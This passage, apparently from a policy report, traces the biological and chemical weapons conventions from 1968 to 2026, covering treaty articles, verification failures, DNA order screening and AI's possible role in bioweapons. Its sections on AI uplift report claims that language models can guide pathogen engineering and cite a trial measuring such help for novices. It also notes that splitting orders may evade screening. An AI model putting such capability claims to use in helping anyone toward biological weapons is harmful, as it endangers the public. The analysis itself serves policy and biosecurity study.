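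- **Investigation by experts.** Britain had wanted a standing procedure for checking complaints. The Convention has only the Security Council.
- **Openness about research.** Britain had wanted to ban research aimed at producing weapons, and to give health authorities access to any research that might arouse suspicion. Article I bans development but does not mention research, and no article requires openness.
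- **A list of advanced states.** Britain had suggested that the treaty take effect only after the ten or twelve countries most advanced in microbiology had ratified it. In the final text, the three depositary governments (Britain, the United States and the Soviet Union) and any nineteen others were enough.

Britain nonetheless joined the sponsors of the final draft on 28 September, as did Canada, Italy and the Netherlands. None of the twelve states that wrote the non-aligned memorandum did.

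### What the articles require

Article I sets out the general-purpose criterion, under which parties may never develop, produce, stockpile, acquire or keep biological agents or toxins "of types and in quantities" that have no justification for protective or other peaceful purposes. The article also bans any weapon or other device designed to spread germs or toxins in an attack. A party may therefore keep anthrax for vaccine research but not for weapons. The criterion goes back to the British paper of 1968, which suggested banning production on a scale with no independent peaceful justification.

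The convention's purpose-based criterion covers organisms that nobody has made yet, including the artificial viruses Lederberg expected. A list of forbidden germs would have been easier to apply, but scientists could have made it obsolete by creating a new one. The criterion is harder to apply because inspectors have to judge a laboratory's purpose, and a laboratory may keep the same culture of bacteria to make a vaccine or to prepare an attack.

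Several delegations shaped the wording. Sweden asked for the broad definition of toxins, which covers them "whatever their origin or method of production" and so avoids the dispute in Washington over the distinction between synthetic toxins and those made by bacteria. Egypt asked for the phrase "never in any circumstances", which partly made up for the lack of a ban on use, because a state that may never possess a weapon can't lawfully keep it for retaliation. Italy and the Netherlands wanted to protect work on defences, so the drafters added the word "protective". The American and Soviet delegations declared that this did not create a loophole.

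Under Article II, parties had nine months after the treaty took effect to destroy their stocks or divert them to peaceful purposes. In 1968, Britain had asked for stocks to be destroyed because a ban on new production alone would have left old weapons available for use, theft or sale. Canada and Morocco wanted each state to notify the depositary governments once it had complied. The treaty does not require this, but the Americans and Soviets called on parties to do so.

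Article III, the one most directly concerned with proliferation, bars parties from transferring the banned items to anyone or helping another state acquire them. The Geneva Protocol had not covered this. In an exchange in Hansard (1968), a member of Parliament asked why the Ministry of Defence passed classified results on chemical and biological weapons to the United States, and the minister answered that the Protocol did not deal with spreading information. The British working paper hadn't proposed a ban on transfers, and the committee's report does not name the delegation that did. The article would have prevented some of what Lederberg feared, such as a great power arming a client state, but it could do little about published science or spying.

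On its own, a treaty binds governments but not private groups. Article IV requires each state to prohibit and prevent the banned activities on its territory and anywhere else under its control. This is the closest the Convention comes to addressing a small group in a makeshift laboratory, but each government chooses its own measures. The committee's report does not name a sponsor for Article IV either.

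A party that suspects another of cheating may complain to the Security Council under Article VI. Hungary, Mongolia and Poland proposed a safeguard clause in 1970 and later drafted a Council resolution to accompany the treaty. Ten delegations, including Britain, Sweden, Japan and Nigeria, suggested stronger procedures to ensure compliance, but gained only an addition to Article V that allows parties to consult one another through the United Nations. The Council's permanent members, which were the countries most able to build a large program, could veto any investigation of themselves.

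Article VII, another addition, promises assistance to a party endangered by a violation. It was meant to reassure countries that feared they could not protect themselves. Argentina, Italy, Morocco, the Netherlands, Nigeria and Britain had asked for the provision, though Britain added that each party would decide for itself whether to help.

Article IX commits the parties to continue negotiating in good faith on chemical weapons. Eleven of the twelve neutral and non-aligned members had asked for stronger wording than the August draft offered, because this commitment was all they would get in return for letting biological and chemical weapons be handled in separate treaties. Article XII provides for a later conference to review the treaty, including the chemical weapons talks.

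Mexico proposed a more definite commitment, under which parties would stop developing and producing the deadliest chemical agents until they had agreed on a treaty. The idea survived only as a separate, non-binding appeal to governments. The General Assembly's disarmament committee voted for the appeal by 96 to none in December 1971, but Britain, France, the United States and eight other states abstained (United Nations, *Question of Chemical and Bacteriological (Biological) Weapons*, 1971). States that would not support even a non-binding pause were unlikely to give up chemical weapons soon, so the non-aligned countries had been right to worry. Negotiators took another twenty years to finish a chemical treaty.

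Article X, the peaceful-use clause, promises the fullest possible exchange of equipment, materials and information for peaceful biology, and requires that the treaty not hamper its members' economic or technological development. The August draft already had such an article, and the same eleven states asked for additions to it. They worried that rich countries would cite the danger of weapons as a reason to withhold vaccines and laboratory equipment. The article can conflict with Article III, because a fermenter sent abroad for peaceful use may also help someone make a weapon. Governments have argued over Article X ever since.

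### How much cheapness counted

In his annual report of September 1968, United Nations Secretary-General U Thant wrote that chemical and biological weapons might in some respects be more dangerous than nuclear ones because they did not require the same enormous spending. He added that almost any country, including small and developing ones, might make them cheaply and secretly in small laboratories or factories.

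Fourteen experts appointed by UN Secretary-General U Thant reported in July 1969 that a sophisticated arsenal of chemical or biological weapons would be very costly and would need a sound industrial base and well-trained scientists. Any developing country could still acquire a limited capability, either by building it or by getting it from someone else. The experts estimated that a single bomber attacking an unprotected population could affect up to 300 square kilometres with a one-megaton nuclear bomb, up to 60 with 15 tons of nerve agent, and up to 100,000 with 10 tons of a biological agent.

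National delegations paid much less attention to who might gain access to biological weapons. In SIPRI's account of the 1968 debates, they argued mostly about the Geneva Protocol, Vietnam and verification. Ethiopia recalled the horror of being attacked with gas before the Second World War. Malta came closest to raising the issue of access when it spoke for the many countries that could not detect an attack or protect themselves, but it was worried about being a victim, not about who else might get the weapon.

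The official texts have the same emphasis. The preamble of the Convention, as reprinted by Kenya's Interior Ministry (2024), calls the use of germs as weapons "repugnant to the conscience of mankind". Neither the preamble nor the General Assembly's resolution mentions that such weapons are cheap. Diplomats may have taken the point for granted after reading the experts' report. They may also have seen that warning about poor countries getting these weapons would make it harder to win those countries' votes.

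The low cost of biological weapons was a good reason to want a treaty banning them, but their doubtful military value did more to make one possible. The best evidence is how governments treated chemical weapons. U Thant had called both kinds of weapon cheap, and people regarded both with horror, though biological weapons more so. Yet governments gave up only biological weapons, for which they had little use, and kept the chemical weapons they thought they might need.

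### France and China

The General Assembly approved the Convention on 16 December 1971 by 110 votes to none, with one abstention, as the international lawyer Tuzmukhamedov records. It entered into force on 26 March 1975.

France was the only country to abstain. It had told the Soviet Union in August 1968 that it would consider a ban on manufacturing chemical and biological weapons, but that supervision was essential, and the Convention provided for none. France was also the depositary of the Geneva Protocol and did not want anything to weaken it. It did not object to giving up biological weapons, and banned them in its own law in 1972.

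China had no part in writing the treaty. The People's Republic took over China's seat at the United Nations only in October 1971, after the Geneva committee had finished its work. When it joined the Convention in 1984, the same year as France, it complained that the text did not explicitly ban the use of biological weapons, provided no effective verification and had no strong sanctions for violators. It also hoped for an early ban on chemical weapons. China stated these objections twelve years after the Convention opened for signature, so they may not fully explain why it first stayed out.

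## Biological weapons control since 1975

The Convention took effect in March 1975 with no inspectors and no secretariat. Half a century later, nearly every country belongs to it, and biological weapons have not spread as widely as many people feared. Richard Guthrie, who reports on the treaty's meetings, gives it much of the credit in CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026). How much credit the treaty deserves is hard to judge, because governments doubted the weapons' military value before they banned them. The treaty did not stop governments that wanted the weapons and were willing to lie. The Soviet Union, one of its three depositaries, went on to build the largest biological weapons program in history.

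### The Soviet Union and Iraq

Within about two years of signing the Convention, the Soviet government set up Biopreparat, which posed as a civilian pharmaceutical organization and worked on biological weapons alongside the army's laboratories. Ken Alibek, its former deputy chief, writes in his memoir *Biohazard* (1999) that the program employed tens of thousands of people. Nixon had hoped that other countries would follow his example in renouncing biological weapons, but Alibek says that he and his colleagues thought the American renunciation was a trick.

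In April 1979, anthrax killed at least 66 people in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk. When American officials asked for an explanation, the Soviet government blamed contaminated meat. The Americans could do little under the Convention, because the Soviet Union could veto any investigation in the Security Council. Matthew Meselson, who had argued against biological weapons to Kissinger, at first found the Soviet story plausible. After the Soviet Union collapsed, he led a team that traced the victims' movements and found that most had lived or worked downwind of a military laboratory. A senior scientist at Biopreparat, part of the Soviet biological weapons program, had defected to Britain in 1989, and President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the program in 1992. Russia, Britain and the United States then agreed to visit one another's sites, but the arrangement broke down within a few years, largely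 over access to military laboratories.

Iraq signed the Convention in 1972 but ratified it only in 1991, after losing the Gulf War, so it was not yet a full party when it built its weapons. Koblentz cites an American intelligence estimate that the Iraqi program cost $100–200 million, and that a significant capability without spare facilities would have cost less than $100 million. A congressional estimate from the same period put the cost of a nuclear program's bomb-material plant alone at hundreds of millions of dollars.

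United Nations inspectors in Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War had powers that no ordinary treaty would give them, but they still took until July 1995 to get Iraq to admit that it had produced biological agents for military purposes. Iraq did not disclose that it had put the agents into weapons until after a senior official defected that August. Supporters of inspections could argue that inspectors had exposed a program that intelligence agencies had understood poorly, while sceptics could reply that this had taken a lost war and a defector.

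Estimates of how many other countries cheated are unreliable. *Putting Teeth in the Biological Weapons Convention* (Issues in Science and Technology, 2002) reported that observers believed about twelve countries had active programs, including Iraq, Iran, Libya, China, Russia and North Korea. After the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American-led search teams found no active program there. Koblentz argues that the secrecy around biological weapons makes governments misjudge what their opponents have and what they intend. Governments underestimated the Soviet program and overestimated Iraq's, so inspections could help clear innocent countries as well as catch cheats.

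### The attempt to add inspections

Members of the Biological Weapons Convention first tried sharing information voluntarily. From 1987 they were supposed to send one another annual declarations about defensive research and unusual outbreaks of disease, and they later expanded the declarations to cover vaccine plants and past weapons programs. By 1995 only 70 of the 139 members had sent any, and only 11 had taken part every year.

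In 1992 and 1993, a panel of government experts studied whether inspections were technically feasible. They concluded that declarations combined with visits could increase confidence and deter violations. The members then created a negotiating body, the Ad Hoc Group, which worked from 1995 to 2001 on a protocol, an additional agreement that would bind the states joining it. In April 2001 its chairman, Tibor Tóth of Hungary, proposed a compromise text with four main elements:

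- Members would have to declare their biodefence and biotechnology sites that were easiest to divert to weapons.
- They could ask one another about anything odd in the declarations, and might follow up with a visit.
- Inspectors would visit declared sites, chosen at random, to check that the declarations were accurate.
- Inspectors could investigate any suspected site at short notice, declared or not, as well as any alleged attack.

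Most delegations were willing to negotiate on this basis. The new administration of President George W. Bush found 37 serious problems with it and withdrew from the talks on 25 July 2001. Other countries considered continuing without the United States but soon dropped the idea.

American officials argued that the protocol would fail to catch violators and so create a false sense of security. The worry was reasonable, because a government with a secret program would not declare it and might clean up a laboratory before inspectors arrived. Other delegations replied that the text was flawed but better than nothing, because a cheat would have to work harder to hide and would risk exposure. The Americans wanted a system that reliably caught violators, while most of their allies would have settled for one that made cheating harder.

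The Americans also objected on behalf of their drug and biotechnology companies. An inspector who saw a microbe strain that a company had spent years developing, or its method for growing it, might learn the company's most valuable secret. An unfounded suspicion could also ruin a firm's reputation. Supporters of the protocol thought it protected business information well enough, since companies could limit what visitors saw. But those limits also reduced what inspectors could learn, which weakened an already imperfect check. Other Western governments had drug companies to protect too, and most of them still preferred binding inspections, which suggests that commercial secrecy alone would not have defeated the protocol.

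The United States also had military secrets to protect. In September 2001, American journalists revealed several classified biodefence projects, including the Pentagon's $1.6 million plant, which was meant to show whether terrorists could build one unnoticed. The US government had not mentioned these projects in its annual declarations. The officials in charge regarded the work as defensive, and it may well have been, but they would almost certainly not have accepted the same assurance from Iran.

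At the treaty's review conference that November, John Bolton, the head of the American delegation, accused several countries of violating the ban and declared the protocol "dead". He offered nine voluntary measures instead, including national laws making germ weapons a crime, tighter rules on access to dangerous microbes, a code of conduct for scientists and better monitoring of disease. Few members had such criminal laws (the United States passed its own only in 1989). The measures were useful against terrorists but did little about the governments Bolton had accused. On the last day the Americans demanded that the conference abolish the Ad Hoc Group. Many delegations refused, and Tóth suspended the conference for a year to keep it from failing outright.

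In autumn 2001 someone posted anthrax spores to American politicians and journalists, killing five people. The FBI eventually concluded that the sender was a scientist at a US Army biodefence laboratory, who had died before he could stand trial. A National Academies panel later said that the scientific evidence alone did not prove this. If the FBI was right, the attacker got his skills and material from work that the Convention allows.

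### The quarrel over Article X

In return for a stronger treaty, developing countries have long wanted the access to peaceful biotechnology that Article X promises. Countries such as Iran say that supplier states break this promise when they refuse export licences to other members of the treaty. Many suppliers coordinate their refusals through the Australia Group, an informal club of exporting countries. Buyers outside the club have no vote on its rules and nobody to appeal to when they are refused.

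The suppliers answer that Article III forbids them to help anyone make biological weapons, including another member. Iraq had bought much of what its program needed from Western companies. An exporter that trusted every signatory would therefore sometimes supply a violator's weapons program, and would itself break the treaty if it had reason to know what the buyer was doing.

Most sales of laboratory equipment raise no such problem, so the two articles rarely conflict. The dispute is about who decides the doubtful cases. Shearer, Vahey and colleagues point out that each state interprets for itself what Article X requires, because no protocol or institution supports it. Importing countries want a way to challenge refusals, while exporting countries insist that they alone decide matters of their own security. The collapse of the protocol made a compromise harder, because a supplier that could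 check how a buyer used a fermenter would have less reason to refuse the sale.

Delegations were still arguing about this twenty-five years later. In August 2026, India and Norway led private talks on sanctions and export refusals, and reported "a very slim and a very narrow landing zone". Delegates agreed on one paragraph about restrictions on transfers after rewriting it to recall what earlier conferences had said. They settled one of its two sub-paragraphs and left the other open.

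States also disagreed over how to pay for a fund that developing countries wanted for cooperation under Article X. India pointed out that the original plan had been to use compulsory contributions, and that supporters had accepted voluntary ones for the sake of consensus. The United States then objected to wording that would let donors other than member states, such as the European Union, contribute. The Netherlands had warned the day before that it was unlikely to contribute if the EU could not.

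Some delegates have privately wondered whether a different forum might do more to control biological weapons. Guthrie himself suggests the Geneva Protocol of 1925 in his reports for CBW Events. It has no equivalent of Article X, so nobody would have to balance security measures against promises of access.

### The working group and the American proposal

In 2022 the members set up a new working group to strengthen the Convention and put verification back on the agenda after 21 years. It covers seven topics, which also include cooperation, scientific advice, openness and national laws. The group decides by consensus, so any member can block its report. Its timetable is nearly exhausted:

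| Date | Meeting | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 8–12 December 2025 | Seventh session | No final report |
| 15 December 2025 | Annual meeting of members | Ended after one day because Russia blocked the agenda |
| 9–13 February 2026 | Eighth session | An extra week, taken from the time planned for August |
| 17–21 August 2026 | Ninth session | Most of the text settled, the hardest parts still open |
| 7–11 December 2026 | Tenth session | The last before the group's mandate ends |
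| 2027 | Review conference | Would act on the group's report |

On 23 September 2025, President Donald Trump unexpectedly told the United Nations General Assembly that the United States would lead an effort to enforce the Convention by "pioneering an AI verification system that everyone can trust". This seemed to reverse the American position of 2001, and Russia called the idea "brilliant". No document explaining the proposal followed. The Trench's *A very thin gruel, indeed* (2026), by a veteran observer of the meetings, notes that Trump gave the subject less than two minutes of a 58-minute speech.

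American officials gave some detail on 15 December at a lunchtime event in Geneva. The first question on their flyer, *Modern Tools for Modern Threats* (2025), was "What exactly is AI?" Thomas DiNanno, the under secretary of state for arms control, suggested using AI to help governments fill in their annual declarations, flag worrying research, monitor supply chains, investigate outbreaks and screen DNA orders. At the end, he said only that verification needed new thinking, and did not connect it with AI.

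Some of these uses are sensible and resemble Sweden's 1970 proposal to collect information about laboratories and look for suspicious trends. Software could read far more declarations, papers and trade records than any international staff. It could not detect work in a laboratory that a government had kept out of the records, as the Soviet government did, and, like a human inspector, it would struggle to tell a vaccine project from a weapons project. Fluegel (2025), in *For Bioweapons Experts, Trump’s UN Speech Presents a Window of Opportunity*, reports that no expert expects AI to close the verification gap on its own. He thinks diplomats should treat the speech as a rare sign of American interest and use it to get support for other improvements.

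The speech does not seem to have changed the talks much. The draft report would create another working group, open to all members, to develop measures for checking compliance, possibly including legally binding ones. At the August session the United States raised questions about the words "legally binding". Iran and Russia have also objected to parts of the draft in recent sessions.

By the end of August, delegations had agreed on 93.5% of the text, either formally or in private consultations. They were further from success than this figure suggests, because the remaining passages include the most disputed ones and no paragraph binds any delegation until all of them accept the whole text. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian ambassador who presided over the 2022 conference, said he was optimistic but warned that without agreement "the whole process risks imploding" (CBW Events, *The final day of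 the penultimate session and some reflections*, 2026).

### Has biology become easy to misuse?

The chairman opened the August session by mentioning new viruses that researchers had designed with AI. King and colleagues reported in *Science* that they had used AI models trained on millions of natural genomes to design complete viruses, and had made 16 that worked. These viruses infect bacteria, not people, and may be useful against bacteria that resist other treatments. In a commentary on the paper, Inglesby and Hanke warned that nobody had yet set up the governance to guide the ability to design viruses safely.

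DNA sequencing and synthesis have become much cheaper since about 2000. The US National Human Genome Research Institute estimated that sequencing one human genome cost about $95 million in 2001 and about $500 in 2022. The price of synthesizing DNA fell more slowly, from several dollars per base around 2000 to less than ten cents by the late 2010s. Lederberg's forecast of artificial viruses has come true, and small laboratories can afford work that once required a large institute.

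In *Phantom Menace or Looming Danger?* (2013), Kathleen Vogel, a scholar of science and security policy, argued that cheap DNA does not give anyone the skill to use it. She interviewed the scientists who announced in 2002 that they had built a virus from synthetic DNA, and found that their success depended on skills they had learned in the laboratory and that their paper did not convey. Commentators had treated the paper as a recipe that terrorists could follow.

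Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley studied whole weapons programs in *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2014) and found that money and equipment explained their results poorly. Scientists had to learn from one another over years, and secrecy hindered this because managers kept teams apart and people could not freely discuss failures. Soviet officials struggled to move even an established process to a new site, although they sent experienced staff along with the documents. This helps explain why biological weapons spread more slowly than falling equipment prices suggested they would.

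Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese religious cult, is the best-known test of the argument. It had a great deal of money, some trained scientists and several years in which the police largely left it alone. In the early 1990s its members repeatedly tried to attack people with germs and toxins, but caused no known deaths. The anthrax they released in Tokyo was a harmless vaccine strain. Their nerve gas, by contrast, killed eight people in Matsumoto in 1994 and more than a dozen in the Tokyo subway in 1995. Richard Danzig and colleagues, who interviewed imprisoned members for *Aum Shinrikyo* (2011), concluded that chemical weapons were more accessible than biological ones to a group of this kind.

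The comparison is useful because the same leaders paid for both efforts, but it covers only one group, different people worked on each weapon, and a better biologist might have changed the result. The tacit-knowledge argument also rests mostly on programs that began before laboratories could order genes online or hire outside companies to do experiments. Tasks that once required hands-on skill often become routine when a company sells a kit or machine for them. In *AI and bio threat assessments*, Vogel lists similar, more recent concerns, including automated laboratories that customers operate remotely and language models that could teach people how to handle pathogens.

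The Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense, whose members are former senior American officials, claims in *AI is the next major biodefense tech priority* (2026) that AI shortens work that once required years of specialized expertise. It also claims that language models can already give meaningful technical guidance throughout the engineering of a pathogen. Researchers can test separately whether a beginner can turn such guidance into results.

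*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) tested how much language models help novices with laboratory work. Between June and August 2025, the researchers randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to work either with language models and the internet or with the internet alone. The participants attempted five laboratory tasks that together represented part of the work of making a virus. The researchers registered their plan in advance, and the people who judged the results did not know who had used AI.

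Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 without it (6.6%). The difference was not statistically significant. The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks and tended to get further before failing. When the researchers pooled the tasks, they estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by about 1.4, but the plausible range ran from 0.74 to 2.62, which includes no effect and a lower chance of success.

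Because only nine people finished, the trial could rule out a very large benefit from AI but not a moderate one. By a rough calculation from the published figures, AI could have nearly doubled the completion rate and the trial could still have produced this result by chance. We can also learn little from the trial about trained biologists or organized teams, who might gain more or less from AI than beginners do. With or without AI, a few beginners in a hundred finished the sequence in one summer. They had a laboratory and did only part of what a weapon would require, but that rate would still leave some concern for a government worried about thousands of potential attackers.

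The trial's most important limitation is that participants used models from mid-2025, which are now several generations old. The biosecurity organization SecureBio and the research institute RAND later read the participants' conversations with the models and found that the models had frequently given incorrect advice, according to a summary in Homeland Security Newswire's *Our Picks*. A lack of tacit knowledge was therefore not the only thing holding the beginners back. This makes the trial less reassuring than its headline result, because developers can correct bad advice in the next model much more easily than they can give a beginner practical skill. No comparable laboratory trial with models from 2026 appears to have been published, so the evidence that AI adds little is out of date, and there is no good evidence yet that it adds a lot.

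### Screening orders for DNA

Building a virus from its published sequence requires DNA, which most laboratories buy from a company. Suppliers can therefore check the customer's identity and compare the order with the sequences of dangerous organisms. A buyer cannot get past this check by reading a paper or asking an AI model, so it is useful however much tacit knowledge the work requires.

The idea of screening DNA orders became popular after 2006, when a reporter for the *Guardian* obtained parts of the smallpox genome by post, according to The Scientist's *Biotechs Bolster Biosecurity to Safeguard the Future of Nucleic Acid Sequencing*. An American advisory board recommended screening guidelines that year, and the government issued them as voluntary guidance in October 2010. Issues in Science and Technology's *Double-Edged DNA* argues for relying on the industry because formal regulations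 take a long time to write and are hard to change when the technology changes. Under a voluntary system, however, a company can charge less by skipping screening, and a malicious buyer needs to find only one company that does.

An American government framework was meant to make screening a condition of federal research funding from April 2025. In May 2025 Trump ordered officials to replace it within 90 days, but they took eighteen months. They issued a national policy on 5 November 2026, which *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026) summarizes from a report in *Science*. Researchers with federal funding will have to buy synthetic DNA, and the benchtop machines that make it, from government-approved suppliers, which must verify their customers and screen orders. The requirements take effect in stages over 340 days, ending in October 2027.

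The biologist Drew Endy called the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress. Kevin Esvelt, who studies biological risks at MIT, also welcomed it but found some of the wording vague. He worries that a buyer could split an order among several suppliers so that none sees all of it. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University noted that the policy covers only new machines. Manufacturers may offer to buy back old ones but don't have to, so people could still use machines already in laboratories to make DNA without ordering it from a supplier. She also pointed out that people can alter organisms without synthetic DNA orders. The National Institute of Standards and Technology, which has to run much of the system, did not receive enough money to do so.

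The largest gap in the rules is that they cover only federally funded researchers, who are probably among the least likely to plan an attack. A privately funded buyer with bad intentions would not be screened unless suppliers chose to screen all customers. Esvelt hopes they will, since a company that has already paid for a screening system has little reason to switch it off for some orders. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* argues that Congress should extend the requirement to everyone and that a law to do so has already been drafted.

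The policy also applies only in the United States. Britain, the European Union and New Zealand have their own efforts, and *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) suggests that foreign suppliers may adopt American standards to keep American customers. That could spread screening faster than negotiations in Geneva are likely to, because it doesn't require consensus among the members of the Convention. But it would work only while laboratories depend on a fairly small number of suppliers that want to sell in the United States.

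## Chemical weapons

Diplomats agreed on the Chemical Weapons Convention twenty years after the Biological Weapons Convention, and this time they included inspectors. The inspectors work for the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague and visit private plants that make plastics, pesticides and dyes. No other arms control treaty opens such an ordinary industry to foreign inspectors. Almost any country with such an industry could make poison gas, and in 1988 the director of the CIA said that as many as twenty countries might be trying.

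### The Geneva Protocol

Gas killed or injured about a million people in the First World War. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 banned its use in war but not its possession. About 110 states had joined by January 1989, according to an account of the time republished by vLex. Many had reserved the right to retaliate in kind, so for them the Protocol was little more than a promise not to use gas first.

The promise not to use chemical weapons mostly protected countries that could retaliate, so a government without them could reasonably conclude that it needed some. MERIP's *Behind the Chemical Weapons Campaign* (1989) reports that Spain and France used gas against rebels in Morocco in the 1920s, and that Italy used it in Libya in 1930 and on a larger scale in Ethiopia a few years later. In the Second World War, Germany, Britain and the Soviet Union all had large stocks but did not use them against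 one another's armies.

### Iraq and the "poor man's atomic bomb"

Iraq had joined the Protocol, but it began using gas against Iranian troops in 1983. Wilson Center's *Part I* cites Iraq's later declarations to the United Nations that it had used 1,800 tons of mustard gas, 140 tons of tabun and 600 tons of sarin by 1988. Mustard gas burns the skin and lungs, while tabun and sarin attack the nerves. Iraq bought many of the ingredients and much of the equipment abroad, and before 1984 it "faced no obstacles whatsoever" in doing so, according to Wilson Center's *Part II*.

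In October 1988, two months after the cease-fire with Iraq, the speaker of Iran's parliament, Hashemi Rafsanjani, called chemical and biological weapons "the poor man's atomic bombs". He said they were easy to produce and that Iran should at least consider them for its defence. He was addressing army commanders, according to the Los Angeles Times' *The World* (1988), though the Federation of American Scientists places the speech in parliament. Western journalists used the phrase to warn about poor countries, but Rafsanjani used it to argue for acquiring the weapons. Iran developed a chemical capability, but later ratified the ban and became a strong opponent of these weapons.

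Gas was cheap, but it was far less destructive than the atomic bomb to which it was compared. The CIA estimated in 1991 that Iraqi gas had caused more than 50,000 Iranian casualties, according to Pearls and Irritations' *The Australia Group at 40*. That is roughly twenty people killed or injured for every ton Iraq said it had used. Gas also does much less harm to soldiers with masks and protective suits, which the richer armies had by then. Because it worked best against people who could not afford protection, the richer armies had less to lose by giving it up.

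### The Australia Group

United Nations investigators confirmed in early 1984 that Iraq was using gas and had obtained some of the ingredients through legitimate trade. Several governments then began to require export licences for such chemicals, but their lists differed and buyers evaded the controls. According to the Australia Group's *History*, Australia proposed that the exporting countries coordinate, and fifteen countries met in Brussels in June 1985. The Australia Group now includes 42 countries and the European Union.

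The Australia Group relies almost entirely on supply-side control. It has no treaty, but its members agree on lists of chemicals, organisms and equipment, and each government grants or refuses export licences under its own law. Governments are supposed to refuse a licence only when they suspect that the buyer will divert the goods to weapons.

The Australia Group claimed in its *Background Paper*, written around 1999, that it had "clearly raised the cost" of acquiring chemical weapons by closing some sources and forcing buyers into less efficient production methods. It added that the higher cost may have led some governments to lose interest, but named none. The claim about cost is plausible, though it comes from the people who run the controls. Iraq is a less encouraging case, because its use of gas increased until 1988, three years after the group first met. By then Iraq had factories and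 experienced staff, which no exporter could take back. The group concedes that licences cannot be a complete barrier in the longer term.

### The Paris conference of 1989

France invited the members of the Geneva Protocol and other interested states to Paris from 7 to 11 January 1989, partly to repair the damage Iraq had done to the Protocol and partly to speed up the talks in Geneva on a full ban. The Los Angeles Times article *Soviets Rebuff Arabs on Nuclear Issue* reported that most of the Arab governments there refused to give up chemical weapons unless Israel joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. They argued that Israel had both nuclear and chemical weapons, so a ban on chemical weapons alone would remove their deterrent but leave Israel its stronger nuclear one.

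Unlike the United States when it renounced biological weapons, the Arab states had no nuclear weapons to fall back on. The Americans replied that chemical and nuclear weapons were unrelated and that linking them would delay a chemical ban indefinitely. They were probably right about the delay, since Israel had no intention of giving up its nuclear arms. But a government that keeps chemical weapons to deter a nuclear-armed neighbor will not believe that the two are unrelated.

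A better reply would have been that gas made a poor deterrent. Israel's army was well equipped to protect its soldiers against gas, and Israel's nuclear weapons could do far more damage than any Arab chemical arsenal. Middle Eastern governments had used gas against Iranians, Kurds and Yemenis, not Israelis. The Arab demand made more sense as bargaining, because the chemical talks were the only negotiation in which other countries wanted something from Arab governments.

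The bargaining failed. The Soviet Union, which might have sided with the Arab states, refused to support the link. All 149 participating states accepted a final declaration, which Morel's *Letter Dated 27 January 1989 from the Representative of France* (1989) reproduces. The declaration called for a "global and comprehensive and effectively verifiable" ban, on a "non-discriminatory basis", and repeated the old aim of general disarmament, but it mentioned neither Israel nor nuclear weapons.

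When the Convention opened for signature in January 1993, most Arab states stayed away because Israel had not joined the nuclear treaty. Morocco, Algeria, Mauritania and Tunisia signed anyway, according to The Independent's *States sign ban on chemical weapons*. Israel signed too, and its foreign minister, Shimon Peres, suggested a mutually verified regional zone free of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and missiles (Peres 1993, *Address by Foreign Minister Peres at the Signing Ceremony*). No such zone exists, and Israel has never ratified the Convention. Every Arab state except Egypt eventually joined, without getting what Arab governments had demanded in Paris.

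The term "non-discriminatory" also mattered for the great powers. In September 1989 President George H. W. Bush proposed that the United States keep 2% of its stockpile until every country capable of making chemical weapons had joined. Many governments saw this as an attempt to copy the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which lets a few states keep their weapons. Bush dropped the idea in May 1991 and also promised to give up retaliation with chemical weapons once the chemical weapons treaty took effect. Negotiators finished the treaty in September 1992.

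### How the Convention works

The Chemical Weapons Convention took effect on 29 April 1997. It bans members from developing, making, keeping, transferring or using chemical weapons, and gave them ten years to destroy any they had. OPCW's *Chemical Weapons Convention* uses the same general-purpose criterion as the biological treaty, so any toxic chemical counts as a weapon unless its owner intends it for a permitted purpose and holds a type and quantity suited to that purpose. Permitted purposes include industry, medicine, law enforcement and defence against gas. Police may therefore use tear gas on rioters, although the treaty bans its use as a method of warfare.

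Inspectors cannot check the purpose of every chemical, so the negotiators added lists, called schedules, to show them where to look. The third column below lists control thresholds, the numbers above which a rule applies. The inspection figures come from the OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Executive Council* (2026).

| Category | Examples and civilian uses | Yearly output a site must declare | Inspections in 2025 |
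|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | Sarin, VX, ricin; almost no civilian use | Over 100 grams, for civilian laboratories | 11 |
| Schedule 2 | Thiodiglycol, for inks and mustard gas | Over 1 tonne, for most chemicals | 49 |
| Schedule 3 | Phosgene, for plastics and once a war gas | Over 30 tonnes | 10 |
| Other plants | Unlisted organic chemicals | Over 200 tonnes, or 30 for some types | 130 |

Each government collects declarations from its companies and sends them to the OPCW, which picks sites to visit. Inspectors compare the plant with its declaration and look for signs of Schedule 1 chemicals. The "other plants" matter because a factory that makes a harmless pesticide may have the equipment to make a nerve agent. Most of the thresholds are low enough to detect an army's program, which needs tonnes of chemicals. A group like Aum Shinrikyo, which made sarin by the kilogram, would fall below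 most of them and would be unlikely to declare its work even if it exceeded them, so the Convention leaves such groups to national laws and police.

A member of the Chemical Weapons Convention that suspects another of violating it can demand a challenge inspection of any site in that country's territory, declared or not. Article IX encourages members to consult first but does not require it. The accused government cannot refuse the inspection, and only the OPCW's Executive Council can stop it, by a three-quarters vote within twelve hours. Blocking an investigation under the biological treaty is much easier, because it takes only a single veto.

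The accused government must let the team inside the perimeter within 108 hours of its arrival in the country. Under managed access, the government may then cover equipment, remove sensitive papers, log off computers and let inspectors enter only some rooms, which they choose at random. If it withholds something, it must make every reasonable effort to show by other means that it has nothing illegal there. The United States proposed inspections "anywhere, anytime" in 1984, but by 1991 it too wanted limits, because such inspections would let foreigners demand entry to American nuclear and aerospace plants.

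No member of the Chemical Weapons Convention is known to have requested a challenge inspection. One likely reason is that the accuser would have to reveal intelligence and would be embarrassed if the inspectors found nothing. A site can also be cleaned up in the four and a half days that inspectors may have to wait for access after arriving in the country. The right to request an inspection may still deter some cheating, but there is no good way to measure how much.

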